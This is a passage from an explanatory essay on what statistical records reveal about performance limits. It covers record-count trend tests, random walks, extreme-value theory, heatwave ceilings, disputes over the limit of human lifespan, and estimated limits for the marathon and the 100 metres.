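For 100 attempts, the difference between the number of record highs and record lows has a standard deviation of about 2.9. An upward trend produces more highs and fewer lows, so a difference several times larger than 2.9 is evidence of improvement. Foster and Stuart also used the sum of highs and lows, which should be about 8.4 after 100 attempts. If results become more spread out over time, both kinds of record become more frequent, so the sum rises, though the difference may stay near zero.

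The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but early results strongly influence it. Glick's table of Vancouver rainfall includes annual totals for 65 years, starting with 1900, which was very wet. Each of the next five years in the table was drier than the one before, so each set a record low. After the first year, the totals contain one record high and nine record lows. The difference of −8 is almost three standard deviations below zero, which looks like strong evidence that Vancouver was becoming drier, but five of the nine record lows came from those early years.

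We can check for a drying trend by reading the table backwards, where it would appear as a series of record highs. There is only one record high, against five record lows. Most of the evidence for a steady decline disappears, leaving a wet start followed by an unlucky run.

The test is better at finding a trend than at showing that one has ended, because long gaps between records are common even in an i.i.d. series. Statisticians later added tests to find the point where the pattern of records changes, and the software package *RecordTest* includes them.

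### Attempts that depend on one another

All these calculations treat each performer's luck as independent. But some results start from the previous one, as share prices do. The simplest model of this is a **random walk**, in which each value equals the last plus a random step, equally likely to go up or down. A random walk has no trend, but after a record the next value starts from that record, so it has an even chance of setting another.

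The record rate in a random walk falls as 1/√(πn), much more slowly than the 1/n rate for i.i.d. attempts. After 100 steps, a walk has had about 11 records on average, compared with about five for i.i.d. attempts. A random walk without a trend therefore often has enough records to suggest a trend if the steps are mistaken for i.i.d. attempts. It also has very long gaps between records, since a series of downward steps can take it far below its old maximum. The expected age of its longest-lasting record grows in proportion to the length of the walk. In a random walk, neither a cluster of records nor a long wait is good evidence that underlying performance has changed.

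Dependence can also make the number of attempts misleading. If all attempts are independent, a record set on attempt 20 has a 10 per cent chance of surviving 180 more. If those 180 instead come in groups of ten that always produce identical results, as closely related AI models might sometimes do, they amount to only 18 independent attempts, and the chance rises to 20/38, or 53 per cent.

### When people stop trying

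The number of attempts per year can also fall. Suppose a sport has had 1,000 attempts, 100 of them in the past year, and the yearly number then falls by 10 per cent a year. There will be 90 attempts next year, 81 the year after, and no more than 900 future attempts in total. The record then has about a 53 per cent chance (1,000/1,900) of standing for ever, even though nothing prevents a better result and the remaining performers are as good as before. With 100 attempts every year, it would almost certainly be broken eventually.

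A high record may itself cause attempts to decline, if people see no point in competing against it. The best record then attracts the fewest challengers and lasts longest, which makes it look even more like a limit. In many sports this is hard to check, because leaderboards leave out most of the attempts that fell short.

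## Can the best results reveal where the limit lies?

The simplest estimate of a limit is the best result so far. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) mentions it as one of the most obvious choices, and people use it whenever they treat a record as a ceiling. This estimate is based on only one of the results, and for a continuous distribution it is always too low, because a better result remains possible.

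The sizes of the top results carry information about a ceiling, although the dates of i.i.d. records do not. If results bunch more and more tightly below some value, a ceiling near that value becomes plausible. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme results, uses this pattern to estimate where the ceiling lies. It rests on two theorems about the upper end of a distribution, neither of which requires knowing the shape of the rest. Engineers use them to plan for floods and heat, and researchers have applied them to human lifespan, running and language models.

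### The best of many attempts

In 1928, R. A. Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett worked out which distributions the best of many i.i.d. attempts can follow, and Boris Gnedenko completed the theory in 1943. The best of n attempts tends to rise as n grows, so the theorem first rescales it, subtracting one number and dividing by another, both of which depend on n. If the rescaled maximum settles into a fixed distribution, the probability that it lies below x must have the form

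exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ sets the location, σ sets the scale, and ξ (xi) is the **extreme-value index**, which describes the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), which is the Gumbel distribution.

Three simple distributions show why this happens. If n attempts are independent and follow the same distribution, the probability that the best of them is no higher than a given level is the probability that a single attempt is no higher than that level, raised to the power n.

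| Distribution of one attempt | Probability for the best of n | Value as n grows | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Below 1 − x/n: (1 − x/n)ⁿ | e^(−x) | −1 |
| Exceeds x with probability e^(−x) | Below ln n + x: (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ | exp(−e^(−x)) | 0 |
| Exceeds x with probability 1/x | Below nx: (1 − 1/(nx))ⁿ | exp(−1/x) | 1 |

The best result approaches the ceiling in the top row, grows with the logarithm of n in the middle row, and grows in proportion to n in the bottom row.

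Statisticians call the three families Weibull (ξ below zero), Gumbel (ξ equal to zero) and Fréchet (ξ above zero). A negative index means a finite ceiling, and a positive one means a heavy tail with no ceiling. An index of zero usually means no ceiling, but Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011), in *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*, note that a distribution with ξ = 0 can have a finite one. This happens when results become so rare just below the ceiling that the tail behaves like a thin one.

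The theorem does not guarantee that the rescaled maximum will settle into a fixed distribution. In the game where people count heads until the first tails, it never does, because the results are whole numbers.

### Results above a high bar

Taking only the best of each batch of attempts wastes data, since the second-best result in one batch may beat the best in another. In the 1970s, James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved a theorem that uses every result above a high threshold u. Let y be the amount by which a result exceeds u. For most familiar distributions, if u is high enough, the share of these excesses that are larger than y is close to

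(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the **generalized Pareto distribution**. At ξ = 0 it becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential distribution. The index ξ is the same as in the theorem about maxima, but the scale σ generally differs.

When ξ is negative, the bracket reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ, and no excess can be larger than that. The ceiling is therefore

u − σ/ξ.

Because ξ is negative, the ceiling lies above u. The corresponding formula for maxima, μ − σ/ξ, gives the same ceiling, where σ is the scale from that theorem. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026) uses this formula to estimate the highest temperatures that power equipment in France might have to withstand.

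Suppose another, busier shooting gallery awards fractions of a point for accuracy, so ties are rare. An analyst sets the threshold at u = 80 and estimates σ = 5. If ξ is −0.25, the ceiling is 80 + 5/0.25 = 100. If ξ is −0.15, the ceiling is about 113. If ξ is 0, there is no ceiling.

To see what ξ measures, consider how far the rounds that clear a bar go beyond it on average. As the bar rises, this average excess changes in a straight line:

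| Bar | Average excess if ξ = −0.25 | If ξ = −0.15 | If ξ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 85 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 95 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

With ξ = −0.25, the average excess falls by one point for every five points the bar rises, reaching zero at 100. With ξ = 0, shooters who pass 95 beat it by as much, on average, as those who pass 80 beat 80. Estimating the ceiling means measuring how fast the average excess falls as the bar rises and extending the line to zero.

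A ceiling found this way may be far above any result people are likely to see. With ξ = −0.25, only one in 160,000 rounds that pass 80 would also pass 99. The gallery's true ceiling could be 100 while its record stayed below 99 for centuries.

### How precisely 50 results fix the ceiling

Suppose 50 rounds at this gallery have scored above 80. The expected number above 90 is about three if ξ is −0.25, five if it is −0.15 and seven if it is 0. Telling a ceiling of 100 from no ceiling therefore depends on a difference of about four rounds, which luck can easily produce.

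The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another. For the usual method of fitting the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard error of ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of results above the threshold. With ξ = −0.25 and k = 50, it is about 0.11. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.46 to −0.04. If σ stays at 5, the ceiling could lie anywhere from about 91 to about 200.

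| Results above 80 | Standard error of ξ | Range for the ceiling, with σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 91 to 199 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 94 to 114 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 97 to 105 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 98 to 102 |

The range for 50 results is lopsided because the formula divides by ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the ceiling grows without bound, so a small error towards zero moves the ceiling far more than an equal error away from it. The bottom of the range is also impossible in most samples, because the best of 50 such rounds would typically score about 93 and the ceiling can't be below a score already achieved. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, warn that intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus a margin" can include impossible values because they ignore this lopsidedness. They recommend checking how well the model can fit the data at each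 candidate value, which allows the interval to be longer on one side.

Holding σ fixed overstates the uncertainty somewhat. Samples that give a more negative estimate of ξ also tend to give a larger estimate of σ, and the two errors partly cancel. Allowing for this changes the range for 50 results to roughly 94 to 166, which is still too wide to tell whether a record of 93 is close to the limit or barely halfway there from 80.

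The interval in Belzile and Davison's rainfall example is lopsided in the same way. They used 142 days on which an airport in Venezuela had more than 27 mm of rain, all before a disastrous storm in December 1999. Their estimate for the wettest day in a typical 50-year period was 148 mm, with a 95 per cent interval from 109 to 247 mm, but the airport recorded 410 mm on 15 December.

More results are also needed when ξ is negative but close to zero, because a distant ceiling is harder to distinguish from no ceiling. Excluding ξ = 0 at the 95 per cent level takes about 35 results above the threshold if the true value is −0.25, about 310 if it is −0.1 and about 1,400 if it is −0.05.

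Small samples also tend to make estimates of the ceiling too low. Belzile and Davison ran 13,000 simulations with samples of 20 to 50 results above a threshold and found that the estimates of ξ were usually more negative than the true value. The estimates of σ were too high, which partly offset this, but projections far beyond the data still tended to underestimate the extremes. In *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, Zeder (2023) reports a similar bias for heatwaves, where short temperature records lead to underestimates of rare heat.

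### Why a thin tail looks like a ceiling

Even a very large sample can suggest a ceiling where there is none. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has no upper limit, yet its best results rise more and more slowly as the sample grows. The table compares it with the gallery's tail when ξ is −0.25, counting only the gallery's rounds above 80.

| Number of results | Expected best, normal distribution | Expected best, gallery with a ceiling of 100 |
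|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 3.2 standard deviations above average | 96.8 |
| A million | 4.9 | 99.4 |
| A billion | 6.1 | 99.9 |

If results follow a normal distribution, increasing the number of attempts from a thousand to a million raises the expected best result by about 1.6 standard deviations, and going from a million to a billion raises it by about 1.2 more. For example, if men's heights were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of a billion men would be expected to be less than 9 cm taller than the tallest of a million. In a sport with such a distribution, records would be broken less often and by smaller margins each decade unless the number of attempts grew enormously, and its followers would probably conclude that it was near its limit.

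At the gallery, each thousandfold increase in attempts closes about 82 per cent of the remaining gap to 100. The normal distribution slows much less sharply, and a trillion attempts would add roughly another full standard deviation. But nobody watches a sport for that many attempts, and over the range people observe, both series simply slow down.

The slowdown also causes the formal method to estimate a ceiling where none exists. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The average excess is 3.7 points over a bar of 80 and 3.2 over a bar of 85. Extending that decline in a straight line gives a ceiling of about 117. Doing the same with bars of 95 and 100, where the average excess falls from 2.5 to 2.3, gives a ceiling of about 144. The estimate rises with the bar because the average excess falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

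Fisher and Tippett noticed this problem in their 1928 paper. For the normal distribution, ξ approaches zero as the number of attempts grows, but a negative value fits better at any finite number. Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019), in *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*, give the approximation

ξ ≈ −1/(2 ln n)

for the best of n draws. That is about −0.07 for a thousand draws and −0.04 for a million, so the approach to zero is extremely slow.

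More data above the same threshold will not correct the mistake. As the sample grows, the estimate of ξ becomes more precise, but it settles on a value that is negative only because the threshold is too low. With several hundred scores above 80 from a normal distribution, an analyst would usually find ξ below zero by more than the margin of error and could report strong evidence for a ceiling that does not exist.

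Raising the threshold helps but leaves fewer results to work with, so analysts try several thresholds and look for a range where the estimates are stable. A generalized Pareto tail keeps the same ξ and the same ceiling at every higher threshold, so an estimated ceiling that climbs from 117 to 144 as the threshold rises suggests that the formula does not yet apply.

### Temperatures above the estimated maximum

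In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada severely tested extreme-value theory. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) studied the temperature on the hottest day of each year, averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The highest value through 2020 was 34.0 °C. A model that allowed for global warming fitted those years very well, with ξ at about −0.4 and a ceiling of 35.5 °C, give or take 1.3 °C. The hottest day of 2021 reached 39.7 °C.

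Philip and colleagues then refitted the model to the same years but accepted only ceilings above 39.7 °C. The index moved to about −0.2, and the model fit the earlier data noticeably worse. They thought the heatwave may have been very bad luck, or may have involved feedbacks that earlier hot days did not, which would mean it came from a different distribution. Analysing the earlier temperatures could not have revealed feedbacks that had not yet affected them.

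The estimated ceilings depended heavily on the choice of model. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, estimated ceilings for 438 weather stations in the region from data for 1950 to 2020. When they analysed each station separately and allowed only for greenhouse gases, the 2021 temperatures exceeded the estimated ceiling at over 38 per cent of stations. Adding drought, urban growth and an index of Pacific Ocean conditions reduced this to 28 per cent. Pooling climate information from nearby stations reduced it to 10.3 per cent, and also accounting for the way one heatwave hits many stations at once reduced it to 3.4 per cent.

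This is good evidence that ceilings estimated from single stations were too low, but weaker evidence that the best model would have given adequate warning. Although Zhang and colleagues kept the 2021 temperatures out of the fit, the evidence is weaker because they designed the model after the heatwave.

Risser (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, points out that an estimated ceiling always lies above the largest measurement used to calculate it. The ceiling can therefore fit its own data and still be wrong, so a fair test needs measurements that the analyst left out. Risser set aside 1,545 exceptionally hot readings from a worldwide collection of 7,992 stations, estimated the ceilings without them, and checked whether the readings fell within those ceilings. Many did, but only when the analysis used modern methods that combine information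 from neighbouring stations.

Forecasters can also avoid setting an exact ceiling. Under a fitted distribution with negative ξ, any result above the estimated limit has zero probability, even if the estimate is off by a fraction of a degree. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) replaces the uppermost part of the fitted curve with a Gumbel tail, which has no ceiling. This change improved forecasts of extreme heat and sea level from past data. A distribution with negative ξ may therefore fit the observed results well without giving a reliable maximum.

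Physics provides another way to estimate the limit on temperature. Air near the ground can get only so hot before the column of air above it becomes unstable and storms or downdraughts cool the surface. According to *Integration of physical bound constraints to alleviate shortcomings of statistical models*, limits calculated this way for the middle latitudes are 3 to 8 °C higher than those from extreme-value statistics. Both methods indicate that a ceiling exists, but the physical one leaves more room for new records.

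### Why a handful of records is too few

Even the complete list of past records is short, with only about 14 expected in a million i.i.d. attempts. If each record were as informative as an ordinary result above the threshold, 14 of them would give ξ a standard error of about 0.2. For a true value of −0.25, the 95 per cent range would run from −0.64 to +0.14, which is consistent with anything from a nearby ceiling to a heavy tail.

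Fitting a curve to past records to see where it flattens has the same weakness. Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, reject that approach because it uses few data and gives inaccurate estimates. They also note that it projects future progress, whereas they want to estimate how fast somebody could run tomorrow. For the men's race they collected 25,244 times by 5,618 athletes and based their main estimate on roughly the fastest 5 per cent of those times, which is still more than a thousand.

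The number of results needed depends on the purpose. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives a rule of thumb that a model with three unknown numbers, such as μ, σ and ξ, needs on the order of a thousand independent extremes. With one maximum per year, that would take about a thousand years of data. Few analysts have that much, which is one reason to use all results above a threshold or to combine data from similar places.

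The simple standard error also assumes that results are independent and identically distributed, but real results often aren't independent. Times by the same sprinter, for example, resemble one another. Einmahl and He found large differences between athletes and used a version of the theory that accounts for them, which reduced the estimated variance by about 35 per cent. Ignoring other kinds of dependence, such as that caused by a tailwind that helps everyone in a race, can instead make an estimate look more precise than it is.

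The near-record results must also be available, because nobody can reconstruct the upper tail of the distribution from the records alone. The ten scores from the village fair include only three above 80, too few for any statistical method to locate the machine's limit.

### A ceiling for present conditions

Every estimate of this kind describes the distribution that produced the data. Einmahl and He define their limit as the best possible time "under the current conditions", which include today's training, shoes, tracks and rules. As in the example of the horse-drawn post, this is a limit of present methods. Extreme-value statistics can identify a limit in principle only if it already constrains present methods.

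A new method can change any of the three numbers in the formula. Suppose the gallery's ceiling is 100, with u = 80, σ = 5 and ξ = −0.25. A better rifle that adds four points to every score raises the ceiling to 104. A training technique that leaves the number of rounds above 80 unchanged but increases their margins over 80 by 20 per cent raises σ to 6, which also gives a ceiling of 104. If a technique changes ξ to −0.15, the ceiling rises to 113. None of these changes would show that the original estimate was wrong for the shooters it described.

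Temperature ceilings have shifted in this way. Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates for 2021 with the same model's estimates at 1950 greenhouse-gas levels. The extra gases had raised the estimated ceiling by more than 3 °C in most of Oregon. An engineer who treated the lower estimate as permanent would have designed for too low a maximum temperature.

Analysts can model a known trend by letting μ or σ change over time, as climate researchers do. But this only works for changes already visible in the data. It doesn't account for an invention nobody has used yet, or for a few performers whose results follow a different pattern from everyone else's.

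### What a well-supported estimate would look like

A convincing estimate of the ceiling would use at least several hundred results close to the best, and preferably thousands, collected under similar conditions. The range for ξ would lie entirely below zero, and the range for the ceiling would have a finite upper end. If ξ = 0 remains plausible, the data are consistent with there being no limit, even if the central estimate of the ceiling is close to the record.

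The estimated ceiling would also stay roughly constant as the threshold rises. Einmahl and He repeated their calculation using between 3 and 7 per cent of the times and reported how the answer changed. This check guards against the mistake with normal scores, but only within the range of the data, because an estimate from a thin tail can look stable over a narrow range of thresholds.

The estimate should then hold for results that weren't used to produce it. An analyst could fit the model to results up to some date, publish the ceiling, and check whether later results exceed it. A few years without a violation would be weak evidence for the ceiling if hardly anyone came close in that time. The evidence would be much stronger if thousands of new results fell just below the ceiling, spaced as the model predicts, and none exceeded it.

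Finally, there should be some reason for the limit besides the scores, such as the number of targets in the machine or the temperature at which air becomes unstable. A well-supported claim about the gallery might then be that, with present rifles and rules, the highest possible score, estimated from 5,000 rounds above 80, is between 98 and 102, and that the estimate barely changes for thresholds up to 90. This would justify saying that a record of 97 is close to the limit for those rifles and rules, but it would leave open what a shooter could score with a better rifle.

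## Did limits inferred from human records hold?

Researchers have published limits on how long people can live and how fast they can run, and enough time has passed to check some of those limits. Past limits on lifespan were too low. According to *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, the Hebrews of the late Bronze Age considered 80 years the longest possible life, and the Romans officially set the limit at 100 or 110. In 1980, the physician James Fries argued for a fixed limit, partly because the highest reported age at death had not been rising, but it rose afterward.

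### A plateau at 115 years

Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, made a similar argument with better data. They used records of 534 people from France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States who had died aged 110 or over between 1968 and 2006. For each year, they took the age of the oldest person to die. This yearly maximum rose by about 0.15 years per year until 1994, then fell by 0.28 years per year from 1995. If there were no real trend after 1995, chance would still produce a slope at least that steep about 27 per cent of the time.

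Dong and colleagues concluded that the yearly maximum age at death had levelled off at 114.9 years. They put the chance of a death above age 125 in any given year at less than 1 in 10,000. The ages of the second- to fifth-oldest people to die each year showed the same pattern. They also found that survival to very old ages had improved most at around age 100 and much less beyond it. They acknowledged that their samples were small and noisy, but Vijg went further in The New York Times (2016): "Humans will never get older than 115."

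The figure of 114.9 is an average of yearly maxima, so the oldest person to die in a given year will often be older than that. The data included Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. We would also expect a flat yearly maximum from i.i.d. attempts if their number stays the same each year, with or without a ceiling. The plateau could be evidence of a limit only if the number of very old people had grown enough to push the maximum up noticeably.

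### How much depended on one woman

Brown, Albers and Ritchie (2017), in *Contesting the evidence for limited human lifespan*, pointed out that the two trend lines rested on only 21 and 12 deaths. Dong and colleagues had also chosen 1995 as the dividing year by looking at the graph, then used the same data to test whether the trend changed then. Anyone who searches a noisy series for its sharpest bend will often find one that looks significant, even if the underlying trend hasn't changed.

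The evidence that people could not live much beyond 115 depended on the year in which Calment died. She died at 122 in 1997, near the start of the second period, so her age raised the beginning of the later line and made it slope downwards. If the two slopes were equal, a difference as large as the one observed would arise about 2 per cent of the time. When Brown and colleagues changed her age to 114, the most common yearly maximum, this rose to 9 per cent, above the customary cutoff of 5 per cent. When they instead kept her age at 122 but moved her life seven years later, so that she died in 2004, the later line sloped upwards.

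The number of attempts had changed too. Newman and Easteal noted in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan* (2017) that the database did not cover France or the United States after 2003. Those two countries had 62 per cent of the verified people over 110 who were alive in 2007. With so many of the oldest people missing, the yearly maximum would tend to fall even if nobody's chances of survival had changed.

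Another group of critics, Maarten Rozing and colleagues, tried the same method on the Olympic long jump, as Medical News Today recounts. They split the winning jumps at 1991, the year of the last world record, and found improvement before it and decline after. The undivided data showed a significant rise over the whole period. Vijg replied that the long jump does have a mechanical limit. He also argued that 20 years without an increase in the maximum age, despite growing numbers of centenarians, "speaks for itself".

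The team defended its choice of 1995 by citing the statistician Francis Anscombe's advice to study graphs as well as calculations. *"Best-Guess" MRAD Provides Robust Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan* (2017) gave a stronger answer (MRAD stands for maximum reported age at death). The team reanalysed a series that the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey had supplied, using a method that estimates where a trend changes slope, and again found a break in the mid-1990s, even after removing several points. This is better evidence that the rise had stalled, but a rise can stall without having reached a ceiling. The reply also limited its claim to "the current technological paradigm" and allowed that new inventions might extend life further.

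### The risk of death after 110

*Human life is unlimited* (Rootzén and Zholud, 2017) used extreme-value theory instead of yearly maxima. It fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to 566 verified lives of at least 110 years and estimated the shape parameter ξ at −0.03, with a 95 per cent range from −0.12 to 0.06. The data were therefore consistent with ξ = 0, which means a constant risk of death after 110. Under that model, a person over 110 has about a 47 per cent chance of surviving another year, whether they are 111 or 118.

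Their analysis also corrected for the way the database was compiled. Suppose it lists deaths from 1996 to 2005. A woman who turned 110 in 2002 is included if she dies at 112 but not if she lives to 116, because she then dies in 2008. The longest lives are more likely to be missing, which can make it look as if there is a ceiling. The Japanese data gave a limit of 116.0 years when Rootzén and Zholud ignored this problem, but no limit when they corrected for it. In the French data, ignoring the problem had the opposite effect and made the risk of death seem to fall with age.

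The paper's title is stronger than these results support. If σ is about 1.4 years, an index of −0.12 puts the ceiling near 122, close to Calment's record age. The 95 per cent range therefore ran from a ceiling near that record to no ceiling.

However, the constant-risk model provides an answer to Vijg's point about the growing number of very old people. If the number who reach 110 grows by 6.8 per cent a year, the expected yearly maximum rises by only about 0.09 years per year, or about 1.8 years over two decades. The maximum in a single year typically differs from its expected value by about 1.7 years, so a flat series of 20 yearly maxima would not be very surprising.

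*Is human life limited or unlimited?* (2018), by other researchers, used a wider set of data and found that negative values of ξ were more likely, which favours a ceiling. That data included a list that Rootzén and Zholud considered likely to be biased by age because it had no clear plan for collecting cases.

Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, also defended a limit. They added that even if Rootzén and Zholud were right, people were unlikely to live far beyond 120. But this second claim is about small probabilities, and it would hold without a ceiling if the distribution of lifespans had a thin enough tail.

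### A limit below 130 looks implausible

*Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) used much more data, including 3,836 people in Italy and 9,808 in France who had reached 105. The results show that the choice of age threshold can create an apparent ceiling. Using everyone over 105 gave a ξ of −0.05 in Italy and −0.06 in France, which would put the ceiling somewhere in the 130s. Using only people over 108 gave −0.01 and −0.02, and a model with a constant risk of death fitted just as well. The risk of death seems to rise until about 107 or 108 and then level off, so a model fitted to the earlier ages as well extends the rise too far.

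Belzile and colleagues suspect that two earlier studies made this mistake. One found a finite limit using data on about 285,000 people in the Netherlands who had died at 92 or older, but 97 per cent of them had died by the age of 101. The other used data on Japanese people who lived to at least 100 and put the limit at 123.

A test that finds no ceiling is informative only if it would probably have found one that existed. To check this, Belzile and colleagues simulated data with ceilings at various ages and counted how often their test detected them. With the Italian, French and international data combined, the test detected a ceiling at age 125 in 99 per cent of simulations, at 130 in 88 per cent and at 135 in 72 per cent. Since the real data showed no sign of a ceiling, they concluded that a limit below about 130 was implausible.

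The simulations assume that the risk of death would rise as people approached a ceiling on age, starting soon after 108 or 110 and following the generalized Pareto distribution. If some biological barrier took effect only after 120, deaths before that age would look the same as they do now. Only one person with a verified age has lived past 120, so the data cannot rule out such a barrier. Researchers also still disagree about whether the risk levels off, and *Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders* cites studies on both sides.

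### The forecast to 2100

Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, extended the constant-risk model to the end of the century. They checked it against 1,119 lives from 13 countries and combined it with projections of how many people there would reach 110. They then simulated the oldest age at death 100,000 times, each time drawing plausible values for the survival rate and the population. Someone broke Calment's record by 2100 in more than 99 per cent of the simulations.

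| Age that somebody reaches by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 124 | 99.9% |
| 126 | 89% |
| 128 | 44% |
| 130 | 13% |
| 132 | 3% |

The model gives these probabilities if roughly 300,000 people reach 110. This growth in numbers is the main reason to expect a new record. Even if 5,000 people had already reached 110, the n/(n + m) rule would give the old record less than a 2 per cent chance of standing after another 300,000 did. The probability of someone reaching 130 is less reliable, because it depends on the risk of death staying constant at ages for which there are almost no data.

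When Pearce and Raftery wrote, the oldest living person was Kane Tanaka of Japan, aged 118. She had already passed the age that Vijg said nobody would exceed, and Ethel Caterham has since passed it too. The more cautious claim in the 2016 paper, that a death above 125 is very unlikely in any one year, has held so far. Such a death would also be rare at present under the constant-risk model, so the two sides differ mainly in what they expect once many more people reach 110.

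### The marathon

In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006; journal version 2008), John Einmahl and Jan Magnus used athletes' personal bests to estimate the best possible performances in athletics. They stated that these limits applied to the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time. From data on 1,546 male marathon runners, they concluded that the record could improve by no more than 49 seconds, according to a Tilburg University press release. Gruisen's bachelor's thesis, *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (2017), which repeated the exercise with newer data, gives their limit as 2:04:06.

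On 26 April 2026, Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, 4 minutes 36 seconds faster than that limit. He was the first person to run an official marathon in under two hours. Yomif Kejelcha finished second in 1:59:41, and Jacob Kiplimo, who finished third in 2:00:28, also beat the previous record of 2:00:35 (NBC Sports, 2026).

Shoes are the best-documented change. In 2017, Nike released the Vaporfly 4%, the first of a new generation of running shoes. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) analysed top performances from 2001 to 2019 and found significant evidence that such shoes improved times. Allowing for them, it predicted that the chance of an official time under two hours would not exceed 10 per cent until 2025. Sawe's run a year later was therefore not very surprising, given a model that accounted for the new shoes.

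Pacing also matters. In 2019, Eliud Kipchoge's official best was 2:01:39, set the year before. That October, he ran 1:59:40 in Vienna behind a lead vehicle and a rotating group of pacemakers (220 Triathlon, *How likely was Sabastian Sawe’s world record at the London Marathon*, 2026). The run did not count as a record, but it showed how much faster a runner could go under different conditions. Sawe had no such arrangement in London, though he ran the first half with five rivals in 1:00:29 and the second in 59:01.

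The number of fast marathon runners has grown as well. Gruisen's list for 2017 had 2,223 men, compared with the 1,546 that Einmahl and Magnus used. Kejelcha was running his first marathon, and Sawe had switched from shorter races only in 2024. Training has probably improved too, but its effect is hard to separate from those of better shoes and stronger competition.

Einmahl and Magnus estimated what was possible under the conditions of the mid-2000s, so a faster time in 2026 does not refute them. But it does show that their figure was no guide to what anyone would ever run. New shoes cannot explain every faster time, because Dennis Kimetto beat the supposed limit by more than a minute when he ran 2:02:57 in 2014, three years before the Vaporfly. Perhaps runners had improved in other ways, or perhaps the estimate was too cautious from the start. Einmahl and Magnus estimated ξ at −0.27 for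 this event, while Gruisen's newer data gave −0.17, which allows more room above the best performances.

Gruisen's own estimate of the limit was 1:59:55, with a 95 per cent range from 1:57:00 to 2:02:09. Sawe and Kejelcha both ran faster than the estimate but within the range. For women, Gruisen put the limit at 2:15:17, only eight seconds faster than Paula Radcliffe's 2003 record, and rated that record among the hardest to beat in any event. Joyciline Jepkosgei ran 2:14:00 in December 2025. Anyone relying on the central estimate would have thought that time impossible, but it was within the 95 per cent range, which extended to 2:12:57.

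Estimates based on the history of the record did worse. In 1998, Liu and Schutz fitted a curve to past marathon times and projected that men would never run faster than 2:00:43, according to Marathon Handbook's *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00*. Kelvin Kiptum ran faster than that in 2023. Their curve also gave 2:02:39 as the best time in 2050, but Kipchoge beat that by a minute in 2018. Unlike Einmahl and Magnus, Liu and Schutz were trying to project future progress, so better training and equipment do not excuse the error.

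### The 100 metres

Most of the limits that Einmahl and Magnus published have held up better. Gruisen compared 21 of them with the world records as of May 2017, and only the men's marathon record had passed its limit. Thirteen of the 21 records had not changed since October 2007, so they were a weak test of the limits. Athletes had set new records in the other eight events and stayed within the estimated limit in seven.

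The men's 100 metres is one of the seven. Einmahl and Magnus put the limit at 9.29 seconds when the record was 9.77. Usain Bolt then ran 9.58 in 2009, a large improvement but still 0.29 seconds slower than their limit. Later estimates were much closer to Bolt's time. Einmahl and Smeets (2009) estimated a limit of 9.51 seconds in *Ultimate 100‐m world records through extreme‐value theory*, and Einmahl and He estimated 9.56.

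| Source | Men's 100 m limit | Men's marathon limit |
|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | 9.29 | 2:04:06 |
| Einmahl and Smeets | 9.51 | – |
| Gruisen | 9.55 | 1:59:55 |
| Einmahl and He | 9.56 | – |
| Official record | 9.58 (2009) | 1:59:30 (2026) |

No sprinter has broken any of these limits, and Bolt's record has stood for 17 years. Einmahl and He based their estimate on the distribution of thousands of fast times, so the case for a nearby ceiling does not depend on how long the record has lasted. They estimated ξ at about −0.20 and gave 9.49 seconds as a cautious bound on the limit, with 95 per cent confidence. Under present conditions, the record probably cannot improve by more than about a tenth of a second. They also said that somebody might well beat their central estimate of 9.56 seconds, since it is about as likely to be too slow as too fast.

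The narrow gap between Einmahl and He's estimated limit of 9.56 seconds and Bolt's record of 9.58 is weak evidence for the estimate. Their data included Bolt's run, so the gap is not an independent check. Estimates of the limit have also moved by 0.27 seconds since 2008, more than the record has improved in that time.

### What the sprint data had that the lifespan data lacked

The limit of 115 years was based on 33 yearly maxima, while the main sprint estimate used more than a thousand fast times. Sample size alone does not explain the difference, since the Dutch study of lifespan had about 285,000 deaths. The results also have to be close enough to the possible ceiling for its effect to show.

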